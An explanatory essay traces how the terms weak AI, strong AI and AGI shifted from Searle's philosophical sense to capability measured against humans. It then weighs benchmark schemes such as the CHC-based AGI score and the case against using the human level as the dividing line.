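# Weak and strong AI as measured against human intelligence, and the case against that comparison

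## What "weak" and "strong" AI have meant

"Weak AI" and "strong AI" classify artificial intelligence systems by how they compare with people. In common present-day use, a strong AI performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. A weak AI falls short of that, usually because it does only one kind of task, as a chess program or a spam filter does. "Narrow AI" overlaps with weak AI, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) overlaps with strong AI, and "superintelligence" means a system far beyond people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the terms in use, found that writers have added newer terms such as "foundation model" and "frontier AI", which they treat as interchangeable, to older ones such as strong AI and AGI.

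Part of the muddle is inherited. The person who introduced "weak" and "strong" was not grading machines at all.

### Searle's distinction

The philosopher John Searle distinguished weak from strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he considered what computer simulations of human thinking tell us about the mind. According to weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program is a mind that literally understands things, and the program itself explains how people understand them. Searle argued against strong AI but had no objection to weak AI.

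Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people readily answer that he didn't. Schank's program could do the same because it held a representation of the sort of thing people know about restaurants. Partisans of strong AI, as Searle described them, concluded that the machine understood the story and that the program explained how people understand stories.

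He argued against both with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to match symbols by shape alone and hand back others in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he returns answers. In time the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Since he has done everything that a computer running the program would do, he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, and that Schank's computer understood nothing either.

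Philosophers and computer scientists have disputed this argument ever since. A common reply is that the man, rules and paper together understand Chinese even though the man alone does not. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field by one of its pioneers, agrees with this reply because no single neuron in Searle's head understands English, though Searle does. The dispute matters a great deal for the philosophy of mind but hardly at all for classifying capability, since Searle stipulates that the answers in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's and the disagreement is over whether understanding is also present.

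Searle's strong AI also did not come in degrees, so a better program would be no closer to it. He thought the same reasoning covered ELIZA, an early program that imitated a therapist mostly by rearranging the user's own sentences, and SHRDLU, a far more elaborate one that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. He granted that a person can understand a language partially, but wrote that the computer's understanding "is not just (like my understanding of German) partial or incomplete; it is zero."

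Later philosophers broadened weak AI a little beyond Searle's remark about a tool for psychologists. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry, weak AI is the claim that machines do or will act intelligently, and strong AI adds the claim that such action can be real intelligence. "Weak" still describes how much is claimed about a machine and doesn't limit the machine's ability. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything would be compatible with weak AI in this sense.

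### How the words came to describe the machine

Tim Tyler's *Against Strong AI*, a short talk urging people to drop the term, offers one account of how its meaning changed. He suggests that outsiders overheard experts arguing about the "strong AI hypothesis" and understood little except that supporters of machine intelligence called the machines strong and sceptics called them weak. They assumed the words referred to power. This new meaning made just enough sense to catch on, and it eventually eclipsed the old one. Tyler thinks Searle's original concept is pointless and the newer usage makes "strong" a dreadful synonym for "smart."

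Tyler gives no examples of anyone mishearing, so his story is probably best treated as a good guess. Published texts show another way the meaning changed, as writers who had read Searle carefully let ability become part of his definition. Nilsson is a clear example. When he introduces Searle's terms, he defines strong AI as the claim that the right program would give a computer a mind, and that this mind could think "at least as well as humans do." Searle's definition doesn't include the second part. A few pages later, Nilsson no longer mentions a mind and uses the terms for two research programs instead of two claims about what a program is. Strong AI now "attempts to mechanize human-level intelligence," while weak AI, the less ambitious of the two, provides aids to human thought.

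The same shift in meaning appears in teaching material. The Open University's course page *Weak artificial intelligence* quotes Searle's definition of weak AI and then describes an "intensely practical, engineering discipline" whose systems show recognizable, "if limited," intelligent behavior. Searle meant a tool for psychologists, but the page extends the term to any useful program, and the word "limited" adds a judgment of ability that he never made.

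By 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" without reference to minds. In a Forbes essay quoted in Treder (2005), *Advanced Human Intelligence*, he described it as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence." He used the brain as his standard and estimated that matching the function of all its regions would require hardware capable of about 10 quadrillion calculations a second. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) gives his forecast that this requirement could be met by 2020. He also replaced "weak" AI with "narrow" AI, which "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks." His examples included programs that diagnose heart disease and land airplanes.

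The term "AGI" came out of dissatisfaction with this vocabulary. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI," seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He objected to Kurzweil's "strong AI" partly because Searle had already used the phrase to mean something else. It also implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting and in some cases false, since IBM's Deep Blue was "a rather strong chess player."

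Goertzel had reservations about the word "general," noting that no real system will ever be totally general because each will handle some kinds of problem better than others. Some systems can still be more general than others, and he distinguished a system's generality from its degree of intelligence.

He learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had used the term first, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *AGI*, a 2025 briefing by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, quotes Gubrud's definition. It covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed," that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. The briefing also gives a simpler definition, now in common use: a hypothetical system at least as capable as people on "the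 vast majority of cognitive tasks." This definition matches the capability sense of strong AI.

"Narrow" took on some of the slight that Goertzel disliked in "weak." In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the term "artificial general intelligence" as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines, after years of work on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the term "a pejorative" that arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly making no progress.

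"Weak" and "narrow" are now often paired. A table in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists "weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI, which it defines as AI that "excels in its domain" but lacks general intelligence. Its examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. "Weak" is an odd label for systems that the same table says excel.

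The idea of superintelligence has a separate origin. In a 1965 passage that Nilsson reproduces, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." By 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz was writing of "artificial superintelligences." Both men meant machines well above the human level. Kurzweil's strong AI had only to match the human range, but *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press, equates superintelligence with AGI, which it also calls "strong AI," and defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains.

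### One program, two verdicts

Schank's story program shows how much the original and later senses differ. It was clearly weak in capability, since it did little more than answer questions about simple stories when given the right background information. Yet according to Searle, people claimed it was strong AI. If they were right that it understood the hamburger story, then it was both strong in Searle's sense and weak in the capability sense.

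If the program's rules grew until it could answer any question on any subject, draft contracts and plan experiments as well as capable people do, it would become strong AI in the capability sense. Searle would deny that it was strong in his sense either before or after the change, since his argument applies to any formal program. His argument is about whether the program understands, which he treats as a separate question from how well it scores on tests. Someone who says that strong AI has arrived may therefore be reporting a measurement or taking a side in the philosophy of mind. This report uses "strong AI" in the capability sense unless it names Searle's.

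### Human-like and human-level

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) points out that writers also often use "human-like" and "human-level" interchangeably. Human-like intelligence works by processes comparable to human thought, while human-level intelligence thinks as well as people do, by whatever means. The two are "logically independent," so a system can have either without the other.

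A pocket calculator is far better than people at long division, but it uses a method unlike the one children learn in school. Conversely, a computer model of the human mind can be very human-like while falling far short of human performance overall. One such model is ACT-R, which John Anderson and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Nilsson recounts that researchers have used it to simulate how people learn and make decisions, and to predict how dialing a cell phone affects a driver's performance, where the aim is to reproduce a human weakness. ACT-R is also a fair example of weak AI as Searle first meant it, a program that helps people study the mind.

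Researchers who want human-level systems have often not cared whether those systems work the way people do. Gubrud said his general systems could be modeled on the brain but did not have to be. For Nilsson, human-level AI meant knowing how to build machines that can do what we now pay people to do, which leaves the builder free to choose the method. He also repeated the observation by Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two critics of human-level AI as a goal, that airplanes fly without mimicking birds.

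Subasioglu and Subasioglu think that definitions based on performance give researchers no guidance on what to build, and they propose to define intelligence by its internal organization. Sorting systems into weak and strong by the human level is a different project, because it looks only at results.

### The human-level scheme

A precise version of the scheme needs a list of cognitive tasks, a way of scoring them, and some people to compare with. The scoring usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers, so that different systems can take the same test. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group on that test, such as schoolchildren, a random sample of adults, or specialists in the subject. *A Definition of AGI*, from a team that Fortune (2026) describes as led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, uses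 a well-educated adult as its reference.

A system reaches human level on a task when it scores at least as high as the human baseline. It is strong if it reaches human level on most of the tasks on the list, and otherwise it is weak. Authors differ over where to set this threshold. METR's wording sets it at the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and Kurzweil set it at the full human range.

This definition combines two quantities. Depth, recorded as *s*, is how well a system performs a given task. Breadth is how many kinds of task it can perform. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, a 2023 grading scheme, use the terms "performance" and "generality" for much the same quantities. A strong system needs both depth and breadth, since it must do well enough on most of the listed tasks.

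A weak system can lack breadth, depth, or both. Deep Blue had great depth in chess but was narrow, because it could do nothing else. The chatbots that METR described in 2025 could attempt tasks in a broad range of domains but were shallow, remaining below the median skilled person in most of them. Schank's program was both narrow and shallow. The scheme classes all of them as "weak," so a reader cannot tell from the word alone which kind of shortfall is meant.

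"Strong" is just as ambiguous in ordinary speech, even though the strict definition requires both depth and breadth. Goertzel's remark about Deep Blue depends on this ambiguity. A strong chess player plays chess very well, and in that sense nobody could call Deep Blue weak. For Kurzweil, a strong AI had to cover the full range of human intelligence, so a machine that only played chess, however well, fell far short.

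## The case for drawing the line at human level

People who draw the line at human level class Deep Blue as weak AI, despite its skill at chess, because so little followed from its success. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor, and in 1976 I. J. Good still thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultraintelligence very near. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) cites both forecasts. By then computers had been beating the best players for about 15 years, and general competence still looked decades away. Chess may have looked like a good sign of general intelligence because a person who plays it can usually also read a lease, follow a recipe and pick up a new card game.

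### The only agreed example

*A Definition of AGI* starts from humans because they are "the only existing example of general intelligence." No theory specifies how much ability, over how many kinds of problem, makes a system general. People clearly have enough, so a researcher can list what people can do and check a machine against the list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), adds that a machine seriously weak in any major human faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

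This is a good reason to begin with humans, but a weaker reason to put the boundary at their level. A LessWrong reference page, *general intelligence*, points out that because humans are the only generally intelligent organism we can look at, we tend to identify generality with our own overall level of ability. A mind of a very different design might have one without the other. Humans prove that general intelligence exists at the human level, but their example doesn't settle whether it could exist well below that level.

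### Taking over people's work

The human level also matters in practice, whatever theory of intelligence one holds. A machine that does part of a bookkeeper's job is a tool for bookkeepers, while one that does the whole job as well as they do can replace them.

Nilsson equated human-level AI with the ability to do paid human work, and in 2005 he proposed testing for that ability directly. He meant his "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal, including his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do. The sample jobs on his 2008 lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as desk jobs such as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

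He also refined the test so that a machine only has to be able to do a job, whether or not anyone automates it. He noted that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. MIRI suggested making the test concrete with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's license. It admitted that this version was a bit "unfair," since probably no single person could pass every exam.

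OpenAI's 2018 charter also ties AGI to work, defining it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Beyond the Turing Test* puts the question more simply: "can it hold down a job?"

*A Definition of AGI* calls its own standard "human-level" and Nilsson's kind "economy-level," because the workforce as a whole knows far more than any one educated adult. Economic value alone would also be a poor guide to generality, since the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. The paper uses a third term, "Replacement AI," for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

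The effect on work is probably the best reason to care about the human level, because machines that reach it change what employers can do, one job at a time. A machine that translates as well as professional translators changes translation whether or not it can clean a hotel room. The argument therefore supports a human line for each job more directly than one line for the whole machine, and Nilsson's measure, the fraction of jobs machines can do, fits it better than a simple division into weak and strong AI.

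### Tests that already exist

Anyone comparing machines with people can draw on more than a century of mental testing. Psychologists give many people a variety of tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and scores within some groups of tests are especially closely correlated. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to infer underlying abilities from these patterns.

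The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory organizes the results into three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A Definition of AGI*, the theory has more empirical support than any other model of human intelligence, and almost all major individually administered intelligence tests now follow it.

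One attraction is that psychologists developed these categories for their own purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits rival definitions of AGI, credits the approach with relying on a theory that the approach's supporters can't rewrite to suit a verdict on AI. These supporters still have to decide how to adapt the tests to machines, weight the abilities and combine the scores.

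Adapting human tests to machines is the hard part. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, calls the science of human testing "powerful and deep" but warns that its tests assume the test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who finds that a woman can understand a long contract doesn't usually check whether she will remember the next day that she read it, but a machine's memory has to be tested separately.

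### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, uses CHC theory to score AI systems. It divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each and splits those into smaller skills. Many of the sample questions are easy for people, such as working out how many pens Janet has after buying several bags of them, telling which of two notes is higher, or recalling what was on yesterday's grocery list. In a speed test, the system draws as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. Graders use the best tests they can find rather than a fixed set of questions, so two graders may score the same system differently.

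A score of 100% stands for a well-educated adult, by which the paper means someone who has mastered all the tested abilities and not simply anyone with a college degree. It published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
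| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points gained, 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing, and ten from sight and hearing. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero because neither model could learn something in one session and keep it for the next. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Hiscott and Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, thought closing this gap would take a breakthrough, but ordinary engineering could probably close the rest. These scores are now out of date, but the project's website still listed no others in August 2026.

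GPT-5 already earned all 10 points for mathematics with a good command of school and introductory college material. A later model that solved every open problem in mathematics would also score 10. Every other ability is capped at 10 points too.

The ceiling is deliberate, because without it a machine could make up for having no memory by being extraordinarily good at algebra, and the total would no longer show how much of an educated adult's range it covered. Khoja and Hiscott therefore advise judging how close AGI is by where models fall short, not where they excel. The drawback is that the score cannot reflect any ability above that adult's level. *A Definition of AGI* covers some of what the score omits by naming further categories, including "Pandemic AI," which could engineer new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI." It says these systems could arrive before or after AGI.

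The equal weighting of the ten scores has drawn more criticism than the ceiling. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information can be generally intelligent, however well it scores on speed. *A Definition of AGI* concedes much of this, noting that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. It therefore recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

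Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the averaging instead. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, the formula is

AGI*ₚ* = [(*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 the geometric mean replaces the formula, and at −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati averages the results for *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (its total in the first version of the scores) to 24%.

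The lower figures look more exact than they are. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small positive number. GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16% depends on the number chosen, and a replacement a thousand times larger would double it.

The line itself stays the same whichever average or set of weights one uses, because no ability can earn more than its ten points, so a system must earn full marks on all ten to reach 100%. The choice matters once people accept a lower score. Khoja forecast a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. With equal weights, a system could score above 95% while missing almost half the points for one ability.

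### A percentile for each faculty

Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, has its own list of ten faculties and doesn't produce a total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

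Evaluators would test a system on private tasks covering every faculty, so that it could not have seen the answers in training. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of the sample the system outperformed on each faculty. A system at the 80th percentile for reasoning and the 30th for attention would reason better than most of these adults but be more easily distracted.

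The paper treats a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness. This is a high standard, because few people beat the median on all ten, and a machine that was average at everything would be more consistent than most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true share is larger, but probably still well under half.

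The framework also shows how much a system's score depends on which abilities are counted. Speed is worth ten points in *A Definition of AGI*, and GPT-5 lost seven of them. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, so the same slowness would not count against any of their ten faculties. Their percentiles also have a ceiling, because a system can't do better than outperform everyone in the sample. They acknowledge that even a good sample would probably miss the full extent of human ability.

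So far this is a plan for measurement. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests did not exist when it was published. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which make up half the list.

### Clear cases without a sharp edge

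Some people who defend drawing the line at human level think it doesn't need a precise definition. MIRI noted that people did useful work with the concepts of "number" and "self-driving car" before they had exact definitions. A concept can be usable if people agree on the clear cases.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used this idea in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, to argue that it does. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had already made a similar case, comparing language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but general-purpose. According to passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary." They take humans as paradigm examples of general intelligence and say that a pocket calculator clearly lacks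 it, "despite superhuman ability at calculations."

They then ask what evidence would persuade us in the case of a person. We judge people by listening to them and watching them solve problems, not by looking inside their heads, and no single test settles the matter. In an account for UC San Diego, the authors' university, Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best language models had reached the first two. They thought it unfair to require the third of a machine, since very few people ever reach it.

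GPT-5 had scored 57% four months before the February 2026 claim that AI had reached human-level intelligence. Better models can explain only part of the difference, since the two sides also treat missing abilities differently. *A Definition of AGI* deducts ten points for having no long-term memory storage. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compared the same failing to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that destroys people's ability to form new memories, and said that such deficits don't mean someone lacks general intelligence. Chen and colleagues reason similarly about other shortcomings, noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move but was no less intelligent for it, and that people have false memories just as language models make things up.

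Duffy's comparison is persuasive about the word "intelligence" but less so about capability. A person with severe amnesia may reason well and still be unable to hold most jobs. If "strong" is meant to describe which work a machine can take over, a lack of memory must count against calling the machine strong.

### The reply

Gary Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is the longer version of a response he published in Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. The three deny that machines have reached human level. Marcus does not object to comparing machines with people, since he also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*.

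The critics' main complaint is that Chen and colleagues mistake high scores for general intelligence, by which the critics mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train systems on the tests themselves or on very similar material. In one set of medical studies, models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unreliable after small changes to the problems. This is a serious problem for any classification based on performance, but it is a problem with poor tests. Evaluators can address much of it by using private questions and unfamiliar tasks, as Burnell and colleagues propose.

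They also argue that similar behavior can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell whether a photograph has people in it, even if they have never seen that photograph before, yet nobody credits them with flexible reasoning. In a study of how people and language models rate news sources, their ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. A different process does not by itself show that a system is weak in the capability sense, and neither does Searle's argument. Misplaced confidence does count against a system, because it is a fault in performance that a good test would find.

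Their economic evidence is less convincing. The studies they cite on how much of an occupation AI can do date from 2023, well before the systems Chen and colleagues had in mind. They also complain that people have recently redefined AGI in economic terms, but Gubrud's 1997 definition already included work.

### Whether human tasks can be both the standard and a bias

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." Later they reject the requirement that an intelligent machine have a body, calling it "anthropocentric bias." They say people would recognize intelligence in an alien that communicated only by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because the definition is itself anthropocentric. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans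 do, the alien may be intelligent without having AGI as Chen and colleagues define it.

They could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, so the definition never required a body and there is no need to accuse anyone of bias. But researchers who use humans as the standard disagree about whether movement counts as cognitive. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills as physical rather than mental, while Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their category of generation.

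A better answer is that doing nearly everything people do is enough for general intelligence but not necessary for it. The alien could then qualify with a different mix of abilities. This fits the authors' aim, as Johnson describes it, of separating what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have evolved. It doesn't quite fit their use of the term AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence," and the alien example supports only a claim about general intelligence.

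So Chen and colleagues can consistently hold both views only if they treat human tasks as evidence of general intelligence, not as its definition. They then need another criterion to separate the human abilities that matter from those that are accidents of evolution. They rule out the pocket calculator because it can do only one kind of task, which suggests that the criterion might be the range of tasks a system can do. That reason would still apply if no human had ever learned arithmetic.

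## The case that strength should not mean human level

If one can judge a calculator's range of tasks without mentioning people, perhaps one can judge a system's strength that way too. Critics of the human-level scheme think so. Their reasoning comes in pieces from several authors, but it amounts to a short argument:

1. A system's strength is a property of the system.
2. The human level is just where one species happens to stand.
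3. A grade that changes when the comparison species changes, while the system stays the same, does not describe the system.
4. So a grade that depends on the human level does not describe a system's strength.

If strong AI means AI that performs at least as well as humans, a machine can become strong or weak without changing. Suppose a machine scores 70% on each of a hundred cognitive tasks on which educated adults average 65%, so it counts as strong. Its owners switch it off for 30 years, during which better schools and medicine raise the adult average to 75%. When they test it again, it still scores 70% but now counts as weak. If an epidemic had damaged everyone's memory instead, a weak machine could have become strong while it was switched off.

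Philosophers call this a "Cambridge change." The usual example is Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died in prison, although she herself had not changed. Her widowhood is still a real and important fact about her. Much of the dispute is over whether "strong" is still worth using if, like "widow," it depends on something outside the thing it describes.

### One place on a longer line

The second premise draws heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes the everyday scale of intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein, and calls it parochial. On his own scale, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues to the right beyond any human. He pointed out that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with minor adjustments at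 most, while a chimp's brain differs much more from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the diagram at a 2006 conference and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, and compared that progress to a train that would probably rush straight through Humanville Station. He suggested, in a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species" that could have started a technological civilization, and that we hold this position because we got there first, not because we suit it especially well.

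Bostrom's remark about civilization only partly supports the second premise. If humans are only just clever enough to start a technological civilization, then our level marks a threshold that matters regardless of who reaches it. But building one took a great many people thousands of years, so the threshold is a poor guide to what a single person or machine must score on a test.

Progress might also slow near the human level, even if it doesn't stop, because people design the systems and write much of the text they learn from. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, though he did not withdraw his claim about the space above Einstein. Slow progress through the human range may reflect how people build AI, and it is weak evidence about how far AI could go beyond that range.

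### Magnus Carlsen and the chess program

Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and deny that human intelligence is general at all. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is one of the best-known critics of the term AGI.

They think people confuse two ideas when calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do many things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that a human can specialize in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They argue that both ideas define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it. Evolution shaped us for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, whereas chess has been easier than walking for computers (Moravec's paradox). We seem general to ourselves because we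 can't see our blind spots. For example, some animals navigate by echolocation, but few people notice that they lack this ability.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He shows how far human adaptation to chess can go, yet the best programs play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. They conclude that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess" and is good only by human standards.

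The Carlsen example repeats the cupboard story with a real person, whose chess looks brilliant beside other people's and poor beside that of programs. But "poor" here means worse than the best computers, so the example only replaces one comparison group with another. An objective standard would be something like how often Carlsen picks a move that keeps his best possible result within reach. The example also doesn't show that people lack breadth, since the program that beats Carlsen can't read a contract or plan a holiday.

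### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to mathematics. The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, concerns methods of searching through a set of candidates for a good one. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be any two such methods and let *f* be a problem, meaning a rule that gives each candidate a value. Let *d* be the list of values that a method finds in its first *m* tries, if it never tries the same candidate twice. Then

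Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where each sum runs over every possible problem *f*. Averaged over all problems, every method does equally well.

For example, suppose that each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements, and that a searcher may open two boxes. Whatever rule the searcher uses to choose them, the searcher will find at least one coin in exactly six of the eight arrangements. Looking in one box before choosing the next doesn't help, because the contents of one box give no clue to the contents of another.

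Now suppose there is always exactly one coin, and it is equally likely to be in the second or third box. Opening those two boxes is now a better method than opening the first two, because it finds the coin every time instead of half the time.

The theorem applies only if all possible problems count equally, and nearly all of them have no pattern. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as arguing that the tasks that matter in our universe, with its particular laws of physics, are not an even sample of all possible problems. The theorem therefore allows one system to be better than another at everything anyone will ever need done.

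Goldfeder and colleagues also offer a looser version of the argument. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets next to nothing. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a bookkeeper, a carpenter and a physicist all use the same arithmetic. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

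Calling an AI "general" means little until someone specifies which tasks count. Majumdar (2026) formalizes this in *The Relativity of AGI*, defining a system's generality as its average score on tasks drawn from a stated mix, within stated limits on computing power, memory and time. A change in the mix, sometimes a very small one, may change whether a system counts as general. Majumdar calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" rather than a definition, partly because human competence is itself adapted to a narrow set of conditions.

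This is also a problem for the first premise, because if generality depends on the mix of tasks, then strength isn't a property of the system alone. The critics can repair the premise by defining strength as what a system can do on stated tasks with stated resources. Strength would then depend on the choice of tasks but not on who else takes the test. The cupboard story still supports the revised premise, since the machine scored 70% on the same hundred tasks throughout.

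### "General" and "universal"

LeCun had already said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

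The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, as No Free Lunch suggests, but his claim was about what a system could learn in principle. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, and Hassabis thinks human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. LeCun also said humans "suck" at chess because we can't hold enough of the branching possibilities in memory. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess, as well as science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

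Goldfeder and colleagues replied in their paper two months later. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say humans have neither, because even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, a real person has limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems.

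Neither test is much use for sorting systems. With unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, including any learning program, so it would pass Hassabis's test just as people do. Nothing passes the opposing test, because a person, a chess program and a thermostat can each handle only a tiny share of the possible problems. Hassabis's example of the invention of chess is a better argument, because it is evidence of how many kinds of things people can actually do.

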